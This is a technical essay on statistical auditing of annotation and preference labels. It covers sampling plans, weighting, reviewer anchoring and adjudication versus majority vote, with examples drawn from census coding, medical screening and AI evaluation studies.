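A single sample always takes the same number of checks, even if the first 50 labels are full of mistakes. Double sampling splits the checks into two samples. In one of the strict plans for a batch of 1,000, the auditor checks 298 labels, accepts the batch if at most four are wrong, and rejects it if more than 11 are. If five to 11 are wrong, the auditor checks another 298 and rejects the batch if the combined total exceeds 11, and can stop checking as soon as it does.

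Sequential sampling goes further by letting the auditor stop after any label. In a simple version, the auditor keeps a running score that compares how well the two error rates explain the results so far. The score starts at 1. With limits of 1% and 3%, each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each correct label multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, so about 54 correct labels cancel one error. With risks of 1% and 5%, the auditor rejects the batch when the score rises above 95 and accepts it when the score falls below about 0.05. Five errors in the first 50 labels are enough to reject the batch, and 147 correct labels in a row are enough to accept it.

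Klie and colleagues simulated these methods on two datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, which marks names in news text, 6.4% of sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the rate was 2.0%. The table shows the average number of items checked under the strict settings.

| | CoNLL 2003 | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
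| Sequential sampling with a cap | 92 | 462 |
| Double sampling, stopping early | 361 | 683 |
| Single sample | 585 | 682 |
| 99% interval of ±1 point, expecting 1% errors | 803 | 992 |
| The same interval, expecting 3% errors | 1,389 | 1,993 |

The figure of 92 is low mainly because CoNLL 2003's error rate is so far above the limit. At 6.4% errors, the score passes 95 after about 90 items on average. At IMDB's 2.0%, halfway between the two limits, the effects of errors and correct labels on the score almost cancel out, and it drifts for hundreds of items. That is why Klie and colleagues advise capping a sequential audit at the size of the single sample. A customer whose vendor's work is usually borderline would save much less checking than the CoNLL figure suggests.

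The US National Center for Health Statistics, which codes medical records for the whole country, tried sequential sampling decades earlier and gave it up. According to Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, the method could in theory have cut the average sample for hospital records from 500 codes to 61. But the verifiers worked through each batch in order, and coding errors were not spread evenly through it. If the audit stopped at item 61, the later records had no chance of selection, so the office couldn't calculate an unbiased error rate. It switched to drawing samples in stages from the entire batch. A labeling team today can avoid the ordering problem by shuffling the batch, although stopping early still distorts an ordinary estimate of the error rate.

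### Two plans for death records

The same office is a good example of how much an audit loses by checking a smaller sample. Coders assigned medical codes to death records in batches of about 2,500 to 3,000. The office originally checked 900 records per batch and allowed up to 45 errors. In the early 1980s it had to save staff, so it began checking 90 records and allowing up to seven errors.

A plan's operating characteristic curve shows how likely a batch is to pass at each true error rate. An ideal plan would pass everything below the limit and nothing above it. Real curves slope, and smaller samples make the slope gentler. Here are some points on the two curves, calculated as if the batches were very large:

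| True error rate | 900 checked, up to 45 errors | 90 checked, up to 7 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | over 99% pass | 99% pass |
| 4% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% |
| 6% | 11% | 83% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 57% |
| 10% | practically none | 31% |

Both plans rarely reject good batches, but the smaller one passes most batches with 6% errors and nearly a third of those with 10%. The office accepted this because its coders' average error rate had stayed between 2.8% and 3.0% from 1980 to 1982, so bad batches were rare. Harris acknowledges that with the smaller plan, the office would be slower to notice if coding got worse.

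If the error rate rose to 6% and stayed there, the larger plan would usually reject the first batch, while the smaller plan would take almost six batches on average to reject one. Lambert's typical labeling contract runs for about six weekly batches, so under the smaller plan a vendor with a 6% error rate would finish the contract without a rejection about one time in three.

The customer could avoid much of this by adding up the results across batches. Ten samples of 90 contain as many checks as one sample of 900, so a running total will reveal a lasting decline even if every batch passes on its own. However, the customer won't learn from the total in time which batches to send back.

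### Why a fixed percentage misleads

Many projects check a fixed share of every batch. For example, two teams in CHEEMS each verified 30% of the labels. The protection this gives depends heavily on batch size, even though checking the same share of every batch seems fair.

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* illustrates the problem with a 10% sample and no defects allowed. If 4% of the items are defective, a batch of 50 passes 81% of the time, a batch of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. A producer of mediocre goods would therefore benefit from delivering them in small batches. Batch size hardly matters when the number of checks is fixed. With 20 checks, no defects allowed and 5% of items defective, a batch of 1,000 passes 35.5% of the time, and an infinitely large one passes 35.8% of the time.

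Preference projects use such rules too. In *MultiWorldBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a human study comparing videos from AI world models. They inspected 20% of each batch of judgments, and if more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong, a different person relabeled the whole batch. The table applies that rule to batches of various sizes.

| Batch size | Checked | Errors allowed | Passes with 20% errors | Rejected with 6% errors |
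| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 35% | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 200 | 40 | 4 | 6% | 7% |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | under 1% | 2% |

With small batches, the rule passes more bad work and rejects more good work. A team that wants the same protection for every batch would do better to check the same number of labels each time. For very small batches, that may mean checking every label, or combining several deliveries before deciding whether to accept them.

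### When honest raters disagree

These plans assume that anyone can recognize an error by looking at it, which is often untrue of preferences. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with one another on 27% of summary comparisons, so if one of them had labeled a batch of 500, it would almost certainly have failed a colleague's audit with a 10% error limit.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by having inspectors check only whether each answer followed the instructions and whether the videos supported it. An inspector who prefers the other video can still approve a label on those terms, so a 10% limit is reasonable. The audits of written explanations in Community Alignment work in much the same way.

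If the reviewer does compare choices, the limits have to allow for normal disagreement. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a good labeler 25% of the time, and the team wants to catch labelers with a rate of 35%. The approximate number of checks is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_r(1-p_r)}}{p_r - p_a}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of failing the good labeler and $z_\beta$ is 1.282 for a 10% risk of passing the poor one. This gives

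$$\left(\frac{0.712 + 0.611}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 175$$

The reviewer would check 175 comparisons and allow up to 53 disagreements. The table gives the numbers for other pairs of rates at the same risks.

| Good labeler's rate | Poor labeler's rate | Checks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15% | about 70 |
| 25% | 50% | about 30 |
| 25% | 35% | about 175 |
| 25% | 30% | about 675 |

The first row could describe a task with clear answers. Detecting a ten-point gap takes less than half as many checks in that row as in the third, because rates near 5% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 30%. The second row describes a labeler who picks at random, since a guesser disagrees with anyone about half the time. Catching a guesser therefore takes few checks, while catching a labeler who is only somewhat worse than the others takes many.

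A team that judges labelers individually needs this many checks for each one. With 20 labelers, 175 checks each makes 3,500 in total. A 5% risk still means that, on average, one good labeler in 20 will fail each round of audits. Dividing the risk by 20, as in the earlier example with ten audits, raises the requirement to about 335 checks each. Few teams can check that many comparisons for every labeler. A ranking based on 30 or 40 audited comparisons per person will mostly reflect luck, except that labelers who are guessing will be at the bottom.

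The team also has to estimate how much disagreement is normal. It can do this by having reviewers judge some of the same comparisons without seeing one another's answers, but the estimate has its own margin of error. For OpenAI's researchers, that margin was four points, a large part of the ten-point gap in the example.

Planting comparisons whose answers reviewers have already agreed on also reduces the number of checks needed. A good labeler's error rate on these should be low, which brings the numbers closer to those in the first row. But reviewers agree most easily on clear comparisons, and a labeler who does well on those may still be careless with close ones.

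### Errors that cluster

Mistakes are seldom spread evenly across a team. Suppose 20 people each label 50 items, and nineteen of them make errors 2% of the time while the last gets half of the labels wrong. The batch of 1,000 labels has an error rate of 4.4%, so it would probably pass an audit with a 5% limit. A random sample of 200 would include about ten labels from the last person, about five of them wrong. An auditor would notice this immediately by counting errors for each labeler, but might miss it by recording only the total.

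Clustering does not bias the estimate for the batch as long as the auditor draws labels at random from the whole of it. The trouble starts when the auditor takes a shortcut, such as picking a few labelers and checking a run of work from each. If $m$ is the number of checks per labeler and $\rho$ measures how alike one labeler's results are, from 0 to 1, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly

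$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If an audit checks 20 labels from each of ten labelers and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 200 checks give about as precise an estimate as 69 random ones.

Related items within a task cause the same problem. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences when annotators mark names in text, because mistakes within a sentence often depend on one another. The equivalent in preference labeling is a ranking. An InstructGPT labeler who ranked nine responses produced 36 pairs from one prompt, and one misunderstanding of that prompt could make most of them wrong. An auditor should therefore sample prompts rather than pairs, and use the number of prompts as the sample size when calculating the margin of error.

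### Checking suspicious labels more often

Random checks find few errors when most labels are right. Auditors therefore prefer to check labels they suspect are wrong, such as those entered within seconds or those that differ from an AI model's. This finds more errors, but it distorts the estimated error rate unless the team corrects for how it selected the labels.

Suppose a tool flags 100 labels in a batch of 1,000. The auditor checks 50 of the flagged labels and finds 15 errors, then checks 50 of the other 900 and finds two. The raw error rate is 17 out of 100, or 17%. But each flagged label in the sample stands for two in the batch, while each of the others stands for 18. Weighting the errors accordingly gives

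$$\frac{15 \times 2 + 2 \times 18}{1000} = 6.6\%$$

This is called inverse-probability weighting, because each label counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. More than half of the estimate comes from two errors in the unflagged group, so one more or one fewer error there would change it by 1.8 points. The table compares this way of dividing 100 checks with two others, assuming the true error rates in the groups are 30% and 4%.

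| Division of the checks | Errors found on average | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 flagged, 50 others | 17 | ±4.8 points |
| At random, about 10 flagged and 90 others | 7 | ±4.6 points |
| 21 flagged, 79 others | 9 or 10 | ±4.1 points |

The even split finds the most errors but gives a slightly worse estimate than random checking. The split in the last row gives the most precise estimate. It follows a rule from survey statistics that makes each group's share of the checks proportional to its size times $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, where $e$ is its expected error rate. Suspicious groups get more checks than they would based on size alone, but large, apparently clean groups still get most of them.

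Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, turned this rule into an adaptive audit for wildlife records from Kenya, where landowners may receive payments based on which species appear on their land. The method groups records by label and camera station and predicts each group's error rate. It updates the predictions after every check and uses them to choose the next record. Part of the selection always depends on group size alone, so that no group goes unchecked. Wrong predictions make the audit less efficient, but the weighting keeps the estimate unbiased.

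With 33,403 labels, the method took a median of 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within ±2 points, compared with 814 when it selected labels purely at random. On three public datasets, targeting reduced the number of checks by 4% to 19%. The reduction was smallest where the groups had similar error rates, which left little to target.

Checking labels in simple proportion to suspicion did much worse. An older method that Lin and colleagues tested needed about 2,000 checks on the Kenyan records with random selection. When it picked groups in proportion to their predicted number of errors, it usually failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks. Labels in the groups that seemed clean were rarely checked, so each error found among them carried a very large weight.

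Their intervals also stay valid no matter when the auditor stops. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the auditor chose the sample size in advance, so an auditor who recalculates it after every ten checks and stops at a convenient moment will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The solution is to treat each possible error rate $m$ as the subject of a series of bets. If $Z_i$ is the weighted estimate of the error rate from check $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is a stake chosen before that check, a bet that the true rate is higher than $m$ grows to

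$$E_t(m) = \prod_{i \le t} \left(1 + \lambda_i (Z_i - m)\right)$$

after $t$ checks. A second series bets that the true rate is lower. If $m$ is the true rate, the bets break even on average, and the chance that either series ever multiplies its starting money by 40 is at most one in 40. The auditor rules out every $m$ for which one of the series has reached 40. The rates that remain form a 95% interval, however often the auditor looks. This removes one of the problems that the health statistics office had with stopping early, since the team gets both an early decision and a trustworthy error rate.

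Automatic flags can't replace the random sample in an audit. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines 400,000 documents sorted by type, in which errors were frequent and mostly went in the same direction. Detectors that flag labels to which a trained model assigns low confidence failed because the model had learned the same mistakes, so only human review could establish the error rate.

Lin and colleagues also direct checks toward the errors that do the most damage. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common antelopes would change little. In the Kenyan data, the diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Preference labels also differ in their effect, and a wrong label on an easy comparison can change a reward model several times as much as a right one. A team could therefore do extra checks on labels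 that contradict the reward model when it scores the two responses far apart, although this won't catch mistakes that most labelers share.

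## Whether the reviewer should see the first label

The audit plans above assume that the reviewer catches every error. In practice, the number caught depends partly on whether the reviewer can see the labeler's answer. In dependent review, the reviewer sees the first label and confirms or changes it. In independent review, the reviewer judges the item without seeing the first label, and someone compares the two answers afterwards.

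A dependent reviewer of the goldfish poems knows that the labeler chose the looser one and decides whether that choice is acceptable, while an independent reviewer decides which poem is better. A reviewer who finds the poems about equally good will probably confirm the first label if they see it, but would disagree with it about half the time if they didn't. Some of the extra agreement in dependent review therefore comes from a reasonable reluctance to overturn close calls. The rest comes from missing errors that the reviewer would have noticed by judging the item from scratch.

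### What the census offices found

Official statisticians encountered this problem decades ago, because they have to turn written answers, such as job descriptions and causes of death, into numerical codes. Harris cites studies at the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics in which dependent reviewers, who could see the first code, accepted up to 70% of the wrong codes. They almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one, but they missed so many errors that the coding looked much more accurate than it was.

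Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes a similar study of the 1965 Swedish census. Three skilled coders independently recoded a sample of records that dependent reviewers had already checked. The statisticians treated the majority's code as correct, then counted the errors before and after the original review. These are the results for an easy variable and a hard one in part of the sample:

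| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Errors before review | 19 (1.7%) | 80 (14.6%) |
| Errors after review | 9 (0.8%) | 53 (9.7%) |
| Reduction | 53% | 34% |

With only 19 errors on the easy variable, the difference between 53% and 34% could be due to chance. But both are far from 100%, and Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that dependent reviewers miss half of the errors.

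Lyberg warns that the study may make the reviewers look worse than they were. When the three skilled coders split two to one, a reviewer who had sided with the minority counted as having missed an error. All three agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. This problem would be worse for preferences, since experts disagree about them more often.

### What missed errors do to an audit

Harris shows the effect on the agency's smaller audit plan, which checks 90 records and allows up to seven errors. If 14% of the codes in a batch are wrong, the batch passes 5% of the time when the reviewer catches every error and 71% of the time when the reviewer misses half the errors. The table extends the calculation to other error rates, assuming the reviewer never marks a correct code as wrong.

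| True error rate | Passes if reviewer misses nothing | Misses half | Misses 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6% | 83% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% | 99% |
| 14% | 5% | 71% | 96% |

A team that knows its reviewers miss half of the errors could allow only three errors instead of seven. Batches with 14% errors would then pass 12% of the time, and batches with 3% errors would pass 95% of the time. This is much better than ignoring the problem, but worse than having a reviewer who catches every error, in which case the same batches would pass 5% and 99% of the time. The team would have to check more labels to recover the lost precision.

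### Correcting the observed error rate

An auditor who knows how often a reviewer makes mistakes can also correct the estimated error rate. Let $\varepsilon$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of wrong labels that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of correct labels that the reviewer marks as wrong. The expected observed rate $p$ is

$$p = s\varepsilon + f(1-\varepsilon)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

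$$\varepsilon = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, but the algebra is the same for people. If a reviewer marks 5% of labels as wrong, catches half of the errors and never marks a correct label as wrong, the true error rate is 10%. If the reviewer also marks 2% of correct labels as wrong, and the total marked wrong is still 5%, the true error rate is only about 6%.

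The observed error rate can therefore be too high or too low, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. If a reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct labels, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 3.8% and too low when the true rate is above that.

To measure $s$ and $f$, a team can plant labels with known answers, some right and some wrong, among the reviewer's ordinary work. It needs many of each kind. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one correction relied on a false-alarm rate measured from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The paper's AI judge made errors on 2% of items from one catalog and 22% from another, so a correction measured on one type of task may not suit another. If the planted errors are more obvious than typical real ones, the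 team will overestimate how well the reviewer catches errors.

The correction is also unreliable when a reviewer barely distinguishes good labels from bad, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If a reviewer marks 30% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones as errors, the correction divides by the difference, 0.2, so a sampling error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

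An audit that finds no errors needs the same caution. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, it takes 119 checks with no error found, rather than 59, to show that the error rate is below 5%. If nobody knows what share the reviewer misses, a clean audit sets no upper limit on the error rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches this conclusion about an AI judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known problem patterns in other AI systems' work.

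### From three blind coders to two

The National Center for Health Statistics relied on independent review for its medical codes. One coder handled a whole batch, and two others coded a sample of it without seeing the first coder's work. A computer compared the results, and a code counted as correct if at least two of the three coders had chosen it.

In an earlier study of death records, all three coders agreed about 90% of the time. These unanimous codes were right 98.5% of the time, compared with just under 80% for codes with a two-to-one majority. Most of the third coder's work was unnecessary, because a third coder can't change the majority once two agree.

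In 1982 the agency switched to two coders, and a third person ruled only when they disagreed. The two coders would agree in all the unanimous cases and in about a third of the two-to-one cases, or just over 93% of the time. From Harris's figures, a matching pair would be right about 98% of the time. If the third person's rulings were right 80% of the time, the final codes would be about 97% accurate, the same as before the switch.

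The agency's yearly quality-control effort fell by 75%, but it had also reduced its samples. Replacing two extra codings per sampled record with one, plus a ruling on 7% of records, would by itself have saved a little under half of the effort.

Preference labeling would benefit less from this method. Two medical coders who are both wrong will often choose different codes because they have many to choose from, but two labelers comparing two responses will always match when both are wrong. If each labeler is independently right 80% of the time, they will differ on 32% of comparisons, like the two AI models in the earlier example. The third person would have almost five times as many cases to settle as in the medical system, and more errors would remain.

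Independent coders can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Lyberg repeats an example in which one instruction assigns code 111 to a diagnosis, and a later instruction changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who miss the later instruction will outvote the one who reads it. The same could happen with the goldfish poems if only one labeler had learned a new rule about popular myths. In one series of tests, an expert judged the majority's code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

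### How a visible label changes judgment

The closest parallel to a senior person reviewing a colleague's judgment is breast cancer screening in England, where two trained readers examine every mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed 1.1 million women's screenings. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time when it was visible. Disagreement was about one-seventh less common when the decision was visible, so fewer of these cases could go to a third reader or a group to be settled.

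When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding that decision from the second reader made almost no difference. The screening centers weren't randomly assigned to hide decisions, and first readers also recalled slightly fewer women at the centers that did, so some of the effect may come from differences between centers. Cancer detection was about the same whether or not the decision was hidden.

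Researchers who extract data from clinical trials have compared the two methods more directly. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* summarizes a study of 30 trials. When one person extracted the data and another checked it, they made more errors than two people who extracted it separately. Separate extraction took 49 minutes longer on average and hardly changed the combined results.

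In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) started with three grammatical analyses of each of 360 sentences, one by a person and two by different computer programs. Trained students each corrected one version without knowing its source. To approve an entry, they had to delete a mark beside it, a step meant to prevent passive approval.

The starting point still affected the result, because the reviewers left in some of the programs' mistakes. Both programs scored 82% when the answer key was the corrected human version, but each scored 88% or 89% when the key was a corrected version of its own output. Another student compared the corrected versions without knowing their sources and preferred the human-based one in 58% to 64% of disagreements about sentence structure.

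Suggested labels have a larger effect on subjective tasks. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people identify themes in community conversations. A majority of five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see its suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. All five chose the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time without suggestions, but 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted it. High agreement among reviewers is weak evidence of quality if they all saw the same label.

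People miss some kinds of errors more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that they believed an AI had taken from company reports. They caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's rules. They missed the other 69%, which is close to the worst result that Harris cites.

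This experiment also shows that dependent reviewers can do harm. One suggested figure was correct, but participants had to know a technical distinction to recognize this, and only 21% accepted it. So a team can't assume that its reviewers' false-alarm rate is near zero just because the medical coders' was. Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to enter the right value for each figure they rejected, although overall accuracy barely changed. A preference project may discourage corrections in the same way if it requires a written reason for overruling a label but not for confirming it.

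Other results are more favorable to showing labels. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that students labeling tweets were 71% accurate without suggestions and 91% with suggestions from a fixed model. But 97% of the suggestions on the test items were correct, so a student who accepted every one would have done better. Students rejected over a quarter of suggestions across the whole study, so they weren't simply approving everything. A visible label helps when its source is more reliable than the person checking it, whereas senior review assumes that the reviewer is more reliable than the first labeler.

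### When reviewers leave most labels unchanged

Projects sometimes report how few labels their reviewers changed. In *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026), at least three trained raters marked signs of states such as interest or hesitation in recorded conversations. An expert then reviewed the marks where no other rater had marked the same state or a related one. The expert could see the marks, so this was dependent review. The table gives the results for a sample of recordings.

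| Recordings | Annotations unchanged | Flagged marks removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online video, with picture | 88.0% | 19.6% |
| Two-person conversations, with picture | 93.4% | 16.2% |
| Online video, sound only | 90.3% | 7.0% |
| Two-person conversations, sound only | 68.7% | 18.4% |

In three of the four groups, around 90% of the annotations are unchanged. Ravi and colleagues present this as conservative review, meant to correct clear errors without forcing the raters to agree. They also acknowledge that most annotations were never reviewed. An annotation could be unchanged because it was right, because nobody reviewed it, or because the reviewer deferred to the rater. One person did most of the reviewing, so that person's habits could have affected all the results.

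The same ambiguity would remain if reviewers had looked at everything. Suppose they leave 90% of labels unchanged and every change they make is correct. The original error rate was 10% if they caught every error, 20% if they caught half, and 33% if they caught 30%.

In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people matched their own earlier preference choices only 68% of the time. A reviewer who confirms 90% of someone else's choices on similar material is therefore probably being influenced by the first label, or is only checking whether the choice is defensible.

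A team can measure this influence by hiding the first label on a random sample of the reviewer's work. If the reviewer agrees with 73% of hidden labels and 90% of visible ones, seeing the label adds 17 percentage points of agreement. The reviewer may have deferred to the label or learned something useful from it. Planting some labels known to be wrong would help distinguish the two.

### The case for dependent review

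Lyberg notes that dependent review is quick, fairly cheap and easy to fit into existing work. Independent review delays feedback, so a coder whose work is getting worse may continue for longer before anyone notices. Harris adds that dependent review works better for simple items such as age and place of birth. The equivalent in preference labeling would be checking whether a labeler filled in every field or followed a clear rule about refusals.

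Dependent reviewers can also read the labeler's reasons. A labeler who spots an invented quotation deep in a long response can point the reviewer to it, while an independent reviewer may miss it and wrongly mark the label as an error. This is probably the best argument for letting reviewers see more than the two responses.

Reviewers may not need to see the label itself, however. Jain and colleagues tested ways of helping people check facts that an AI model was unsure about. Showing the model's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the model was right, but made people significantly less accurate when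 it was wrong.

A preference project could copy this by turning a labeler's reason into a neutral prompt, such as "check whether the quotation in response B exists". This works for factual claims but not for matters of taste, because a reason like "the imagery in B is fresher" reveals which response the labeler preferred.

A persuasive reason is also poor evidence that the labeler chose carefully. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as their choice. They did not report 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were no different in length or timing from explanations of choices they had actually made. The page showed only one response, so a labeler who could see both would probably notice more often. But people can evidently write a plausible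 defense of a choice they never made, and a reviewer who reads only the defense may accept it.

One compromise is to have the reviewer choose first, then see the first label and the reason for it, and then confirm or change the choice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced their reliance on it. The reviewer's first answer would give the team an independent agreement rate, and the final answer could still take into account something the labeler had noticed. This takes as long as independent review, so a team with little money might use it only on the random sample it uses to estimate the error rate, and use dependent review to find obvious mistakes in the rest.

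## Whether adjudication gives better labels than a vote

When independent reviewers give different answers, the team can adjudicate, through a senior ruling or a discussion, or it can collect more labels and take a vote. Adjudicators can weigh the reasons behind each answer, while a vote counts only the answers. But adjudication also lets a few people overrule everyone else, and those people may be no more accurate.

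### What triggers adjudication

The strictest rule sends every disagreement to an adjudicator. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study in Egypt, three ophthalmologists graded each photograph. Unless all three agreed, one of two consultants with at least 14 years of experience decided the grade.

A looser rule is to adjudicate only when there is no majority. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI tutors in which three crowd workers answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether each item illustrated the risk it was meant to test. A senior researcher ruled only when all three answers differed, which happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%).

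The workers may have disagreed often despite the low rate. When three labelers choose between two responses and can't mark a tie, at least two of them always agree, so this rule would never send anything to an adjudicator. If each labeler is independently right 80% of the time, the stricter rule would send 48% of the same comparisons.

Teams that collect graded answers can also look at how far apart the answers are, as HelpSteer2 did when deciding whether to add two more raters. A rule like this skips mild disputes, such as when one labeler finds the rhyming goldfish poem slightly better and another finds it slightly worse.

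Other projects use judgment to decide which labels to adjudicate. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare the logic of long research reports written by AI models. An expert re-examined a pair if all three verdicts differed, or if the disagreement seemed to reflect real ambiguity rather than a minor difference in interpretation. This can catch a wrong two-to-one vote, but someone has to decide which votes to send to the expert, and two people might choose different ones.

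Chen and Zhang (2023) first sort disputes by cause, scoring each item separately for disagreement and ambiguity. Items with more disagreement go to a discussion that produces new guidelines, while the team collects missing context for the ambiguous ones. If a user asks for a poem "for my class" without giving the students' age, labelers could discuss the request at length without learning what the user needed.

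### Rulings and discussions

Hazra and colleagues used both methods. In an earlier stage, two undergraduates checked each item for scientific errors and discussed any disagreement. A senior researcher decided only if they still couldn't agree.

Adding a third opinion is somewhere between a ruling and a vote. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, two ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and a third joined if they disagreed about whether disease was present. The final grade was the median. If the first two chose "none" and "moderate" and the third chose "severe", the result was "moderate", so the third grader couldn't overrule the others. But when reviewers choose between two responses and the first two disagree, the third vote always decides. A senior reviewer's ruling then differs from a third vote only in who gives it and what that person can see.

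The materials given to Zhao and colleagues' adjudicator included the scoring guide, both reports and the annotators' reasons. The adjudicator then either chose the verdict with the best support or wrote down which criteria settled the dispute. Seeing arguments for both sides probably biases an adjudicator less than seeing a single label, but knowing that the vote was two to one could still sway the decision, so a team could show the reasons without the vote count.

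Adjudicators can discuss cases without meeting in person. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared panels of retina specialists who met in person with panels who worked remotely at different times. The two kinds of panel reached nearly the same grades, and the remote panels given a structured list of disease features needed fewer rounds to agree.

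### When adjudication should beat a vote

Suppose three labelers are each right with probability $a$, their mistakes are independent, and they split two to one. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\frac{3a^2(1-a)}{3a^2(1-a) + 3a(1-a)^2} = a$$

When three labelers split two to one, the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two, leaving only as much evidence as a single label. An adjudicator's ruling is therefore better than the vote if the adjudicator is more accurate on these comparisons than one labeler. This may be fairly easy to achieve, since even trained coders' two-to-one decisions on death records were right just under 80% of the time.

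But an adjudicator who is only slightly more accurate than the labelers doesn't help much. The earlier calculation for OpenAI's summaries put labelers at about 82% accuracy and researchers at about 84%. At those rates, three labelers would split on 43% of comparisons, and having a researcher rule on every split would raise overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding two more ordinary labelers would work better, since a majority of all five would be right on about 92% of the splits, compared with 84% for the researcher.

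This calculation assumes that people can't learn from one another's reasons. Suppose one response contains an invented quotation. Labelers who notice it choose the other response, and those who don't choose the one with the quotation. If the three labelers disagree, they discuss it, and whoever noticed the problem can show the others.

| Chance that each labeler notices | Vote of three is right | Discussion is right |
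| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 49% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% |

Discussion has a large advantage here because only one person has to notice the problem, while a vote needs two. It can't help if nobody notices, because there is no disagreement to discuss. The person who notices also needs evidence to convince the others. A labeler can show colleagues that a quotation doesn't exist, but not that loose verse is better than rhyme.

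### Evidence from eye disease

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists used a five-step scale to grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they all accepted one grade. The researchers compared this consensus with the majority vote from before the discussion.

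The consensus and the vote differed on 113 of 1,813 photographs, or 6.2%. The consensus was more severe in 97 of these. The next table shows how many of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease each method found, counting the consensus as correct.

| Method | Cases found |
| --- | --- |
| One specialist | 74% to 82% |
| Vote of the three specialists | 88% |
| Vote of the three specialists and three other ophthalmologists | 85% |

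Adding three less specialized graders to the vote didn't close the gap. The pattern looks like the invented-quotation example. In 80 cases the vote was "no disease" but the consensus found some, so one specialist had probably seen a sign that the other two missed. Early signs of the disease can be tiny bulges in blood vessels, which are easy to miss but also easy to point out. A specialist examined the cases where the other ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus. Missed bulges explained 36% of the differences, and another 20% involved image flaws that could be mistaken for disease, such as marks from dust on the lens.

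However, the researchers had no independent way to check the labels. Since they treated the consensus as correct, every change from the vote counted as a correction, even if the specialists had talked one another into a mistake. The specialists also found the boundaries between grades vague and agreed on more precise definitions as they went. Some of the 113 changes therefore reflect definitions they didn't have when they voted. A fairer test would be to teach other specialists the new definitions and then take their vote.

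The study also can't count signs that all three specialists missed, because they discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed.

Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, tested whether each of three grading methods gives the same result when repeated. Readers at a center that evaluates eye photographs graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale that clinical trials use to measure outcomes. The methods were two readers backed by a senior adjudicator, a majority vote of at least three readers, and a single reader, and each was repeated from the start.

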